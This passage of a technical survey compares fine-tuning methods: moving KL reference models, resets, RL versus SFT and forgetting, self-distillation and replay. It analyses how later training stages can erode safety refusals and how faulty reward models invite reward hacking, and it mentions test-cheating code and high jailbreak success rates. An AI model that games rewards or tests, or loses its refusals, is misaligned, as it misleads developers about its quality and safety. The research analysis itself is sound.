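When the tone stage begins, refusals are 9.4 times as likely as under the base model, so the second term lowers the weight of each refusal by 0.45. Compliant answers are about one-sixteenth as likely as under the base model, so it raises the weight of each by 0.55. The gap between the two adjustments is exactly 1, the same as the safety stage's reward for refusing. At the start, the tone stage therefore has the unintended effect of pushing the model to comply as hard as the safety stage pushed it to refuse.

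This calculation applies only to prompts in the tone stage's training data. If those include no harmful prompts, the penalty doesn't act directly on the model's responses to harmful prompts, and refusals change only because the network uses the same weights for all prompts.

The base model can also stay as the reference if every later stage includes the safety reward. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by exp(safety reward/β) and exp(tone reward/β) gives the same optimum as moving the reference. But this requires keeping every earlier reward, which someone fine-tuning a downloaded model seldom has.

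The Bayesian case for moving the reference between stages is strong and not very controversial. Most RL recipes already do this, using the model from the start of each stage as that stage's reference. The Bayesian case does not support resetting the reference within a stage, because that counts the same evidence twice.

### What repeated resets do to the optimum

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the effect of resets within a stage. Call the original reference π₀ and train until the model reaches its optimum:

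π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the missing constant only makes the probabilities sum to one. Now make π₁ the reference and train again on the same reward:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2·r(y)/β).

Each further round adds another r(y)/β to the exponent, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/(β/k) ).

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of strength β/k.

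In the previous section's example, the reference gives one response with probability 0.001, and that response earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At β = 0.5, one round of training multiplies the response's odds by 7.4, which raises its probability only to about 0.007. But if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, these increases compound.

| Rounds at β = 0.5 | β that gives the same optimum in one run | Probability of the response |
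|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

On this analysis, a developer could get the result of five rounds by setting β to 0.1 from the start. If resets work better than a lower β in practice, the reason must be how training reaches the optimum, which the formula does not describe.

### Moving the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO with a moving reference. ("TR" stands for trust region, after optimisation methods that allow each step to go only so far from the current point.) It comes in two forms. The hard update copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps. The soft update mixes the weights after every step:

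new reference weights = α · (current model's weights) + (1 − α) · (old reference weights).

With α = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. At α = 0.6, a value often used in the experiments, the reference has absorbed 99% of a change in the model after five steps, so it follows the model very closely.

One argument for moving the reference is that DPO gradually learns less from the pairs it trains on. The gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is β times the increase, relative to the reference, in the model's log-odds of the better response over the worse one. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 when m reaches 4, at which point the pair hardly affects training.

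DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to texts that the preference data doesn't cover. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this shift is hard to reverse once it has begun because the loss flattens. Copying the model into the reference resets m to zero and the weight to 0.5. In a toy problem where a tiny recurrent network learned from a single preference pair, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the pair, while both forms of TR-DPO lowered it.

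The results on language models are more mixed. Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were trained with TR-DPO on dialogue and on summarisation, and GPT-4 compared their outputs with those of ordinary DPO on 500 prompts. The smallest model did best with the soft update on dialogue, where it won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4%. Across both tasks, all three sizes and both kinds of update, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve cases, and the other four were all at the two larger sizes.

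Some of those wins are hard to credit to the resets. Going by the dataset and batch sizes in the paper, a summarisation run lasts about 573 steps. With τ = 512, the reference resets only once, near the end of the run, when the learning rate is already a small fraction of its peak.

The gains were larger on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The base model, after an SFT stage and ordinary DPO, scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Resetting the reference every 32 steps raised the score to 27.7%, and resetting it every 256 steps raised it to 20.3%. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the DPO score came from another group's paper, whose set-up these experiments copied, and 32 was the best of the five intervals tried on this benchmark. On the version Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, hard updates raised the score from 40.3% to 42.8%.

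They also checked whether a smaller β would have done as well. On dialogue, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and plotted GPT-4's ratings of the responses against KL divergence from the starting model. Near the starting model, the methods had about equal ratings. Farther away, ordinary DPO's ratings fell first, and TR-DPO's were higher at the same divergence. So distance from the starting model was a poor guide to quality, at least for responses to the 150 prompts tested.

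### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

In the best-known use of resets, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours. The tasks were mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with answers that a program could check.

They kept a tiny KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Without any penalty, the model soon settled on a narrow range of outputs, which left GRPO little to compare, and even this small penalty reduced the problem. They argued that others' advice to drop the penalty in reasoning training suits raw base models, whereas they started from a model that could already reason coherently and was worth staying close to.

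They found that the penalty could dominate the loss later in training and shrink the updates. So when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimiser's state, which holds running averages of past gradients.

The clearest evidence comes from the first reset. The first run had become unstable, and continuing it led to a sharp drop on a programming test. After the reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores rose again. But the reset also cleared the optimiser, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

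The later runs don't help separate the two, because the team also added instruction-following data, penalised responses that never ended, doubled the number of samples per prompt for a while, and finally doubled the maximum length.

By the end, the model had gained 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle gain partly reflects formatting, since the original model tended to put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. These results show that a model can keep improving over a long run with resets, but not how much the resets contributed.

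The explanation that the penalty had grown too large is also a little puzzling, because at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 1,000 nats reduces the reward by only 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether lowering β works as well as a reset, as it should if the penalty were the problem.

The researchers used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for the true preferences. They labelled pairs of summaries with the gold model and fitted a separate reward model to those labels. They then trained language models against the fitted reward model with GRPO and measured how often the gold model scored the resulting summaries above the dataset's own. This set-up shows when a model raises the learned reward without writing better summaries. In the runs with resets, they moved the reference every 200 steps. For the Pythia models, they tuned β separately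 with and without resets.

| Win rate on TL;DR, in % | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference helped a great deal in three of the four GRPO comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. With resets, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model outperformed a model nearly three times its size trained with a fixed reference.

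Resetting the reference model made little difference in DPO. TR-DPO was slightly worse than DPO on both Pythia models and slightly better on both Qwen models, which doesn't fit well with what Gorbatovski and colleagues found on the same task. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help by steering training away from a reward model's mistakes, and DPO has no separate reward model.

On the smaller Pythia model, resetting the reference worked better than lowering β. It also worked better than a schedule that kept the original reference but reduced the penalty to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on, though that schedule beat a constant β. Yet the schedule and the resets have the same optimum in every round, according to the formula above.

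The most informative comparison is between a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and a run with resets at β = 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. Around that point in training, the learned reward model scored the two runs about equally, as the formula predicts, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher. Two models can evidently get similar learned rewards for summaries of quite different quality.

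Ackermann and colleagues think the difference comes from the shape of the reward around the solution. Right after a reset, the gradient grows and the reward climbs. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the model settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward. As this happened in their runs, agreement between the learned and gold reward models also improved.

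A plausible reason is that a learned reward model's worst errors are often narrow peaks, where an odd response scores far above almost identical ones. A model in a flat region is less likely to be on such a peak. But their proof assumes continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, whereas text is discrete. They also acknowledge that a reward model could be wrong over a broad flat region.

The advantage of resets disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had win rates of 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed penalty, and 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and often stopped early, so there may have been too few resets to matter. At all three sizes, the best method directly penalized the size of the gradient and used no reference model.

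### Changing what the penalty charges for

Some researchers want to loosen the penalty, either instead of moving the reference or in addition to it. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, object to the direction of the usual KL divergence. Reverse KL heavily penalizes new responses, which in their view keeps a model within what its base model could already do. Their method, RAPO, uses forward KL, which mainly penalizes a model for dropping old responses.

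Reverse and forward KL penalties differ greatly for responses that are rare under the reference. If the model samples a response that is a billion times less likely under the reference than under the model itself, the reverse KL penalty is about 20 nats. In RAPO's estimate of forward KL, the penalty for a single sample levels off at 1 as the reference probability approaches zero.

RAPO also weakens the reference where rewards are low by making its probabilities more even. It raises them to a power between 0 and 1, using a lower power for a lower reward, and then rescales them to sum to 1. For example, a power of one half turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

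Deng and colleagues allowed each model 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to see whether training had taught it to solve anything new. On the 2024 problems, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B solved 77.7% at least once, the version trained using GRPO with reverse KL solved 74.4%, and the version trained with RAPO solved 80.9%. On the 2025 problems, the figures were 64.6%, 65.7% and 71.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the 2024 problems with RAPO than with no training. Each set has only 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem. RAPO both changes the divergence and copies the current model into the reference during training, and these results can't separate the effects of the two.

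*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model frozen but uses it as an editor.

1. The model in training answers a prompt.
2. The original model receives the prompt and the answer, with instructions to repeat the answer if it is right and otherwise to correct it as little as possible. In the coding experiments it also sees the reward.
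3. The reward function scores the corrected version, and the method discards it unless it scores higher than the first answer.
4. An extra loss trains the model towards any correction that survives, in the same way as SFT on an example response.

The training model can therefore move any distance from the original as long as its answers are good. It is pulled towards a correction only when the original model can improve on its answer. As the training model gets better, this happens less often, so the constraint relaxes by itself.

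In tests with Llama 3.2 3B on dialogue and code, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both kept rising with the refiner. With a fixed KL penalty both levelled off, and with no constraint the model eventually collapsed. The test was hard on the other methods, though, because Ma and colleagues had raised the learning rate until training with a fixed penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty until training was stable again.

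The paper also compares the refiner with DAPO, a strong RL method, on Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. The average score over four coding benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner added. The refiner's advantage over DAPO is therefore 3.7 points, or about 13%. The paper reports it as 30.8%, which is actually the relative gain over the untrained model. The untrained model scored only 12.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. That is very low for a model built for coding, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

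It is unclear whether this comparison involves a fixed penalty. Ma and colleagues credit DAPO with starting the move away from KL penalties, and *Scaling Up RL* also lists it among the works that argue for removing them. Yet Ma and colleagues' table of settings gives a KL coefficient of 0.01 for their DAPO run, and they discuss it as an example of fixed regularisation. If the run had no penalty, the result shows only that training on corrected answers helps, which is less surprising. The refiner also used more computation, taking 26.3 hours against 17.8.

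A more basic problem is that the refiner relies on the same reward as the rest of training. A fixed reference at least penalises bizarre text when a bad reward favours it. In the coding set-up, the refiner is instructed to copy any answer with full marks exactly, so a program that passes the tests by cheating would go through unchanged.

### How far a moving reference can drift

For rewards between 0 and 1, a frozen reference limits total change to 1/β nats. Moving the reference after each round raises that limit to k/β after k rounds, so critics worry that total change is no longer limited.

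The ceiling on very rare responses rises much faster. If the original model produces a disastrous response one time in a billion, and a faulty reward gives that response full marks and every other response nothing, then at β = 0.5 its probability is only 0.002% after five rounds, but 33% after ten and 78% after eleven.

The refusal example also works in reverse. Suppose a faulty stage lowers the safety-trained model's refusals from 0.94 to 0.10. If developers then move the reference, later stages will preserve the 0.10. If they keep the safety-trained model as the reference, a later stage with a neutral reward will bring refusals back up to 0.94. A moving reference preserves harmful changes just as it preserves useful ones, and I think this is the more serious form of the objection.

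One reply is that distance from the original model isn't harmful in itself, and the ratings Gorbatovski and colleagues collected support this for moderate distances. They also found that moving the reference too fast, with α = 0.9 or a reset more often than every 16 steps, made training unstable. On dialogue, a reset every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%, although an even shorter interval had worked best on Llama 3. Developers would therefore have to find a suitable interval for each model and dataset. It is still unclear whether the extra distance weakens safety, because the jailbreak attacks in the same paper succeeded at least 94% of the time against every model, with or without a moving reference.

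Another reply is that developers choose the number of resets. Five rounds at β = 0.5 put the same limit on the optimum as one run at β = 0.1, and developers can calculate that limit beforehand. This reply works for a few hard resets, but it fails for soft updates after every step, because the reference then stays too close to the model to constrain it.

Developers can also penalise distance from both the original model and the latest one. This limits drift but loses some of what the earlier stage taught. In the refusal example, with equal weights, the base model's 0.10 and the safety-trained model's 0.94 combine to 0.58, so the tone stage would still undo a good part of the safety training.

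Elastic Reset, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, moves the model instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the weights during training, and periodically replaces the model with that average and restarts the average from the original weights. Each reset pulls the model back towards its starting point but undoes some recent learning.

None of these replies addresses the risk that a faulty stage will produce the new reference. A team can reduce that risk by testing the model on its earlier behaviours before making it the reference, and keeping the old reference if the model fails. *Scaling Up RL* does nearly the opposite, using a fall in validation scores as one of its signals for a reset. That can work if the team resets the reference to a snapshot from before the fall. Otherwise the penalty will hold the model close to a version that has just got worse.

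## The case for training on the model's own outputs

A third group of researchers thinks the penalty matters less than where the training responses come from. RL trains on on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the current model. Most SFT trains on off-policy data, which come from elsewhere, such as a human expert, a stronger model or an old copy of the same model. These researchers blame off-policy data for much of the forgetting that SFT causes.

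### Why RL tends towards a nearby solution

Suppose that correct responses earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. Sample many responses from the starting model, π₀, and discard the incorrect ones. The rest follow a filtered distribution, in which correct responses keep their relative odds and incorrect ones have probability zero. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, show that no other always-correct distribution has a smaller reverse KL from π₀. If p is the total probability that π₀ gives to correct responses, then for any always-correct distribution q,

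KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖filtered π₀) − log p.

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the filtered distribution.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by trial and error. The starting model gives the algebra solution 30% of the time, the trial-and-error solution 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves algebra at 97% and trial and error at 3%, which is 1.17 nats from the starting model. SFT on a textbook that always uses trial and error moves the model 4.61 nats away, with the same perfect score, while SFT on one that always uses algebra moves it only 1.20 nats. SFT can land close to the starting model or far from it, depending on where the examples come from.

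RL does this filtering gradually, raising the probability of correct samples a little and then sampling again from the updated model. *RL's Razor* proves that this process converges to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting policy. The proof assumes a binary reward, a suitably convex family of policies that includes an always-correct one, and an almost exact fit to the filtered distribution in each round. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family.

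Ordinary RL also takes small gradient steps, which favour responses that are already common. If we follow the exact gradient on the three probabilities above until errors fall to 1%, the odds of algebra over trial and error grow from 30 to about 440. The model ends up 1.13 nats from where it started, barely farther than the filtered distribution with the same error rate (1.11 nats), but it has almost stopped using trial and error.

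The argument also depends on the two solutions earning equal rewards. If a scorer gave trial and error 1.0 and algebra 0.9, the difference would push RL without a penalty toward trial and error, the distant solution.

### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared SFT with RL that used a binary reward and no KL penalty (GRPO for the language model). They measured forgetting in the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and code, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

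The experiments compared RL and SFT by training dozens of models with different settings and taking the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task and old-task performance. With RL, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the new task improved. With SFT, gains on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tasks.

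A toy task small enough for hundreds of runs made it possible to test what predicts forgetting. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the digit task had many perfect solutions. The network then trained on the digits alone, and the drop in its accuracy on clothing measured the forgetting.

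The experiment compared RL with two versions of SFT. One always used the labels 0 and 1, and the other chose between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Plotted against the forward KL from the starting network, KL(π₀‖π), measured on the digits, forgetting fell on one curve for all the methods. A quadratic fit gave the R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The size of the weight changes was a much worse predictor, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure.

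The same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71 in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

The most persuasive experiment drew the SFT labels for each digit from the always-correct label distribution nearest to the starting network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. In the toy task, then, RL's advantage came from the solution it found, which SFT could also reach with suitable labels.

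Another experiment on the chemistry task tested whether RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers. A simplified RL method that used only correct samples retained about as much as GRPO, while an off-policy method that trained on both good and bad responses behaved like SFT. These results suggest that RL forgets less because its training data comes from the model itself.

### What *Retaining by Doing* adds

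Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and tested it on the other two tasks as well as on mathematics and two safety datasets. For SFT, they used only the correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

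| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

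All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement. SFT produced larger gains on instruction following, but GRPO caused much less forgetting in every row.

GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to 0 instead of 0.05. The balance of gain and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, which generally learned less than GRPO but forgot far less than SFT on five of the six model-task combinations.

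Their results with the model's own responses are harder to explain. In a method they call Self-SFT, the starting model answered every prompt five times and was then fine-tuned on its correct answers. These answers are samples from very nearly the filtered distribution, so the theory in *RL's Razor* predicts little forgetting. Yet after Self-SFT on MMLU, the one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's responses.

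Generating new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch worked much better. On instruction following and MMLU, this roughly matched or exceeded the gains from ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. It also takes less compute than generating them at every step.

One possible explanation is that Self-SFT moves the model too far from its starting point. Its examples come from near the starting model, but a high learning rate and repeated passes over a fixed dataset can move the model well away from the distribution that produced those examples. Consistent with this, the Llama model trained on MMLU ended 39.3 nats from its starting point with Self-SFT and 4.1 nats with GRPO.

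### Forward and reverse KL

Penalised RL minimises reverse KL, which only lightly penalises dropping old responses, so it might be expected to forget more than SFT, which minimises forward KL. Chen and colleagues tested this using bell curves to represent the model and the old and new behaviours.

When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved more of the old behaviour than reverse KL, as expected. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of the new behaviour, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one over the old behaviour and a spare one somewhat closer to the new. Reverse KL moved the spare curve across and left the old one largely in place. Forward KL also moved weight from the old curve to the new one, and the model lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A lower learning rate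 prevented this loss, but the model then failed to learn the new behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-curve case because they already have many kinds of behaviour.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let the model produce old behaviour with probability w and new behaviour otherwise. If the two never overlap and the new part is already right, the SFT loss on new data alone is

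log[ 1/(1 − w) ].

At w = 0.75 the loss is 1.39 nats, and it reaches zero only at w = 0. The model therefore loses the old behaviour even though it represents that behaviour perfectly. Minimising reverse KL to a target that mixes old and new behaviour keeps the old share. It also hardly distorts the old behaviour, because the bound on that distortion contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

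However, the theorem compares reverse KL towards a target that contains the old behaviour with forward KL towards data that omits it. Reverse KL towards the new behaviour alone would also drive w to zero, and their own analysis shows that SFT retains the old behaviour in proportion to the old data in its training mix. The target contains the old behaviour because the objective penalises leaving the reference model. The theorem therefore supports penalised RL, but doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little forgetting with no penalty (β = 0).

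Training on one kind of prompt can also damage answers to another. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism for this in a simple linear classifier. Suppose a teacher is always right and always words "yes" the same way, but varies between "no", "nope" and "incorrect". SFT scores "yes" higher than any one form of "no", so "yes" becomes the top-scoring word for some prompts whose correct answer is no. Because all tasks share the same weights, the error spreads to tasks the model had already mastered.

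Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes such errors over a limited stretch of training, while RL causes none. The proof assumes that the model starts out giving equally correct wordings equal probability and that RL uses exact gradients. Real models give some of these wordings higher probability than others, and RL can widen the gap, as in the algebra example.

### On-policy learning from demonstrations

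RL needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good responses. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. The model being trained, called the student, sees only the question. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also sees a demonstration and a request to answer in its own words. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.

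On tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The perfect score is not very surprising, since the demonstration contains the answer. The more important result is that this prompted model, which serves as the teacher, was only 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT was 1.26 nats away.

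When a model learned three tasks in sequence, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with SFT. SDFT also helped teach the model facts about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. On questions that required using those facts indirectly, accuracy was 98% with SDFT and 80% with SFT.

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that gave only final answers lowered a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5%, probably because it taught the model to reason less. With the same demonstrations, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) raised accuracy to 43.7%.

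The teacher alone doesn't explain these gains, because training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's responses worked worse than training it on its own responses. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which gives the teacher feedback such as error messages, likewise reports that the student learned less and forgot more with SFT on the teacher's successful answers than with on-policy training.

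SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On the chemistry task, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points.

### How much of the gap is the learning rate?

The strongest challenge to this view came in November 2026, in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. Joshi, Srebro and Malach reran experiments from both the SDFT paper and *Retaining by Doing*, with lower learning rates and smaller batches for SFT. On tool use, these settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points, or about one question on the 97-question test, and preserved 9.27 points more of the older abilities.

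They also repeated the worst MMLU case in the table above, in which Llama had lost 38.5 points after SFT in a separate experiment. With better settings, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU with essentially no loss. When they trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use, gentler SFT in the second stage preserved the model's chemistry performance about as well as SDFT did.

The SDFT paper chose each method's settings by the score on the new task alone, so a setting that scored one point higher would be chosen even if it caused much more forgetting. SDFT was less sensitive to its settings than SFT, but Joshi and colleagues found settings at which SDFT also forgot badly for very little gain.

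Chen and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They tried Self-SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate, and it forgot less but didn't reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues may have got a different result because they used smaller batches, which allow more updates in each pass through the data. The criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs over many settings, but its language-model runs never used an SFT learning rate below 0.00001.

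Off-policy training therefore doesn't necessarily cause forgetting, but on-policy training retains old abilities over a wider range of settings. This helps a developer who can't test every old ability.

The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. After SFT, the smaller Qwen model even beat the RL models on a hard science test outside its training data.

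*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a token-level reason why training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting. SFT data contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability while confidently predicting another. The model's own samples seldom contain such tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the SFT loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks, even though the data were still off-policy.

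### Does distance on the new task cause forgetting?

The relabelling experiment in *RL's Razor* is good evidence of a causal link in a small network, because changing the target distribution changed the forgetting. For language models, the evidence is weaker and mostly correlational. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across their two smallest models. Their one-billion-parameter Llama model moved 70.6 nats with GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks, but moved only 39.3 nats with Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 34.6 points. Pooling tasks with very different amounts of KL probably weakens the correlation, but even on MMLU alone, Self-SFT moved this model less than ordinary SFT and made it forget more.

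*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relation between KL and forgetting while teaching models new facts. Larger KL correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another. Each correlation is based on only six models, so these results cast doubt on the relation but don't refute it.

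Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task is a stand-in for the quantity that matters, which is KL on the old task's prompts. For responses of at most H tokens, and an old-task reward that varies by at most B, they prove that

change in old-task reward ≤ B · √( (H/2) · D ),

where D is the average KL per token from the old model to the new one, on the old prompts and the old model's responses. With H = 200, B = 1 and D = 0.0001, the reward can change by at most 0.1. No such guarantee follows from KL on the new prompts.

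KL on the new prompts and KL on the old ones can still rise and fall together when the tasks share enough of the network, which may be why the new-task measure worked so well in the toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why changing a model's behavior on the new task disturbs old knowledge. KL on the new task therefore looks useful as a warning of forgetting, but a low value seems to be weak assurance that the model has kept its old knowledge.

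### When the wanted behaviour is far away

RL's good record of retaining earlier abilities also depends on the tasks. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier study of image-and-text models used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included them. They built a sequence of newer tasks, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and found that standard RL caused catastrophic forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty was measured only on the current task, and it slowed learning without preventing the forgetting.

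Other work on images also finds that on-policy training can leave substantial forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost about 20 points to forgetting on an image classification task whose classes were introduced in groups. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) reduced forgetting in another on-policy RL method by 79.8% by adding explicit controls on risky updates, so on-policy data alone had left much avoidable forgetting.

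*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a large pretrained robot model learned tasks one after another with RL and LoRA. Forgetting returned when the researchers replaced RL with SFT, used a small network or removed LoRA, so on-policy training was necessary in that setting but not sufficient.

Chen and colleagues saw the same limit in their bell-curve simulations, where training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from the model's spare curve. The formula for the filtered distribution gives one reason to expect this. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, any model that always succeeds must be at least −log p nats from it in reverse KL. That minimum is 6.9 nats if the starting model succeeds one time in a thousand, and 13.8 if it succeeds one time in a million. When success is this rare, RL may still find the nearest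 solution, but even that solution is far from the starting model.

RL may also fail to improve the model if none of the sampled outputs succeed, because it then has nothing to reinforce. The usual remedy is a short SFT stage on demonstrations before RL, but *TSRL* (2026), a paper on training agents, warns that this stage may cause forgetting that RL can't fully undo. If Joshi and colleagues are right, carefully chosen settings would reduce that risk.

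Demonstrations in the prompt can help when the model doesn't produce a behaviour on its own but can follow an example of it. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a simplified version of self-distillation in which hints mark the difficult steps of a solution. Training then changes only the weights for those steps, whereas SFT changes the weights for every step and can overwrite earlier tasks. But the proof assumes that the pretrained model already gives every difficult step a small, nonzero probability.

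Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning first, even with demonstrations. The teacher in SDFT is the same model with a longer prompt, so it offers little guidance towards a way of answering that the prompt can't elicit.

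## The case for protecting chosen behaviours with stored data or separate weights

A KL penalty on the new task's prompts penalises every change in the model's responses to those prompts, but not changes in its responses to other prompts. A fourth group of researchers would instead specify what the model must still do after a stage, then rehearse or test those behaviours and let everything else change. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters may badly need it to keep refusing to guess at dosages, but may not mind if it gets worse at writing poetry.

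### Replay and its history

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data:

loss = loss on new data + λ · loss on old examples.

The trainer can adjust λ or change how much of each batch comes from the old data. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, replay measures the harm to an old task on real examples at the current weights, so the estimate doesn't become outdated as the weights change.

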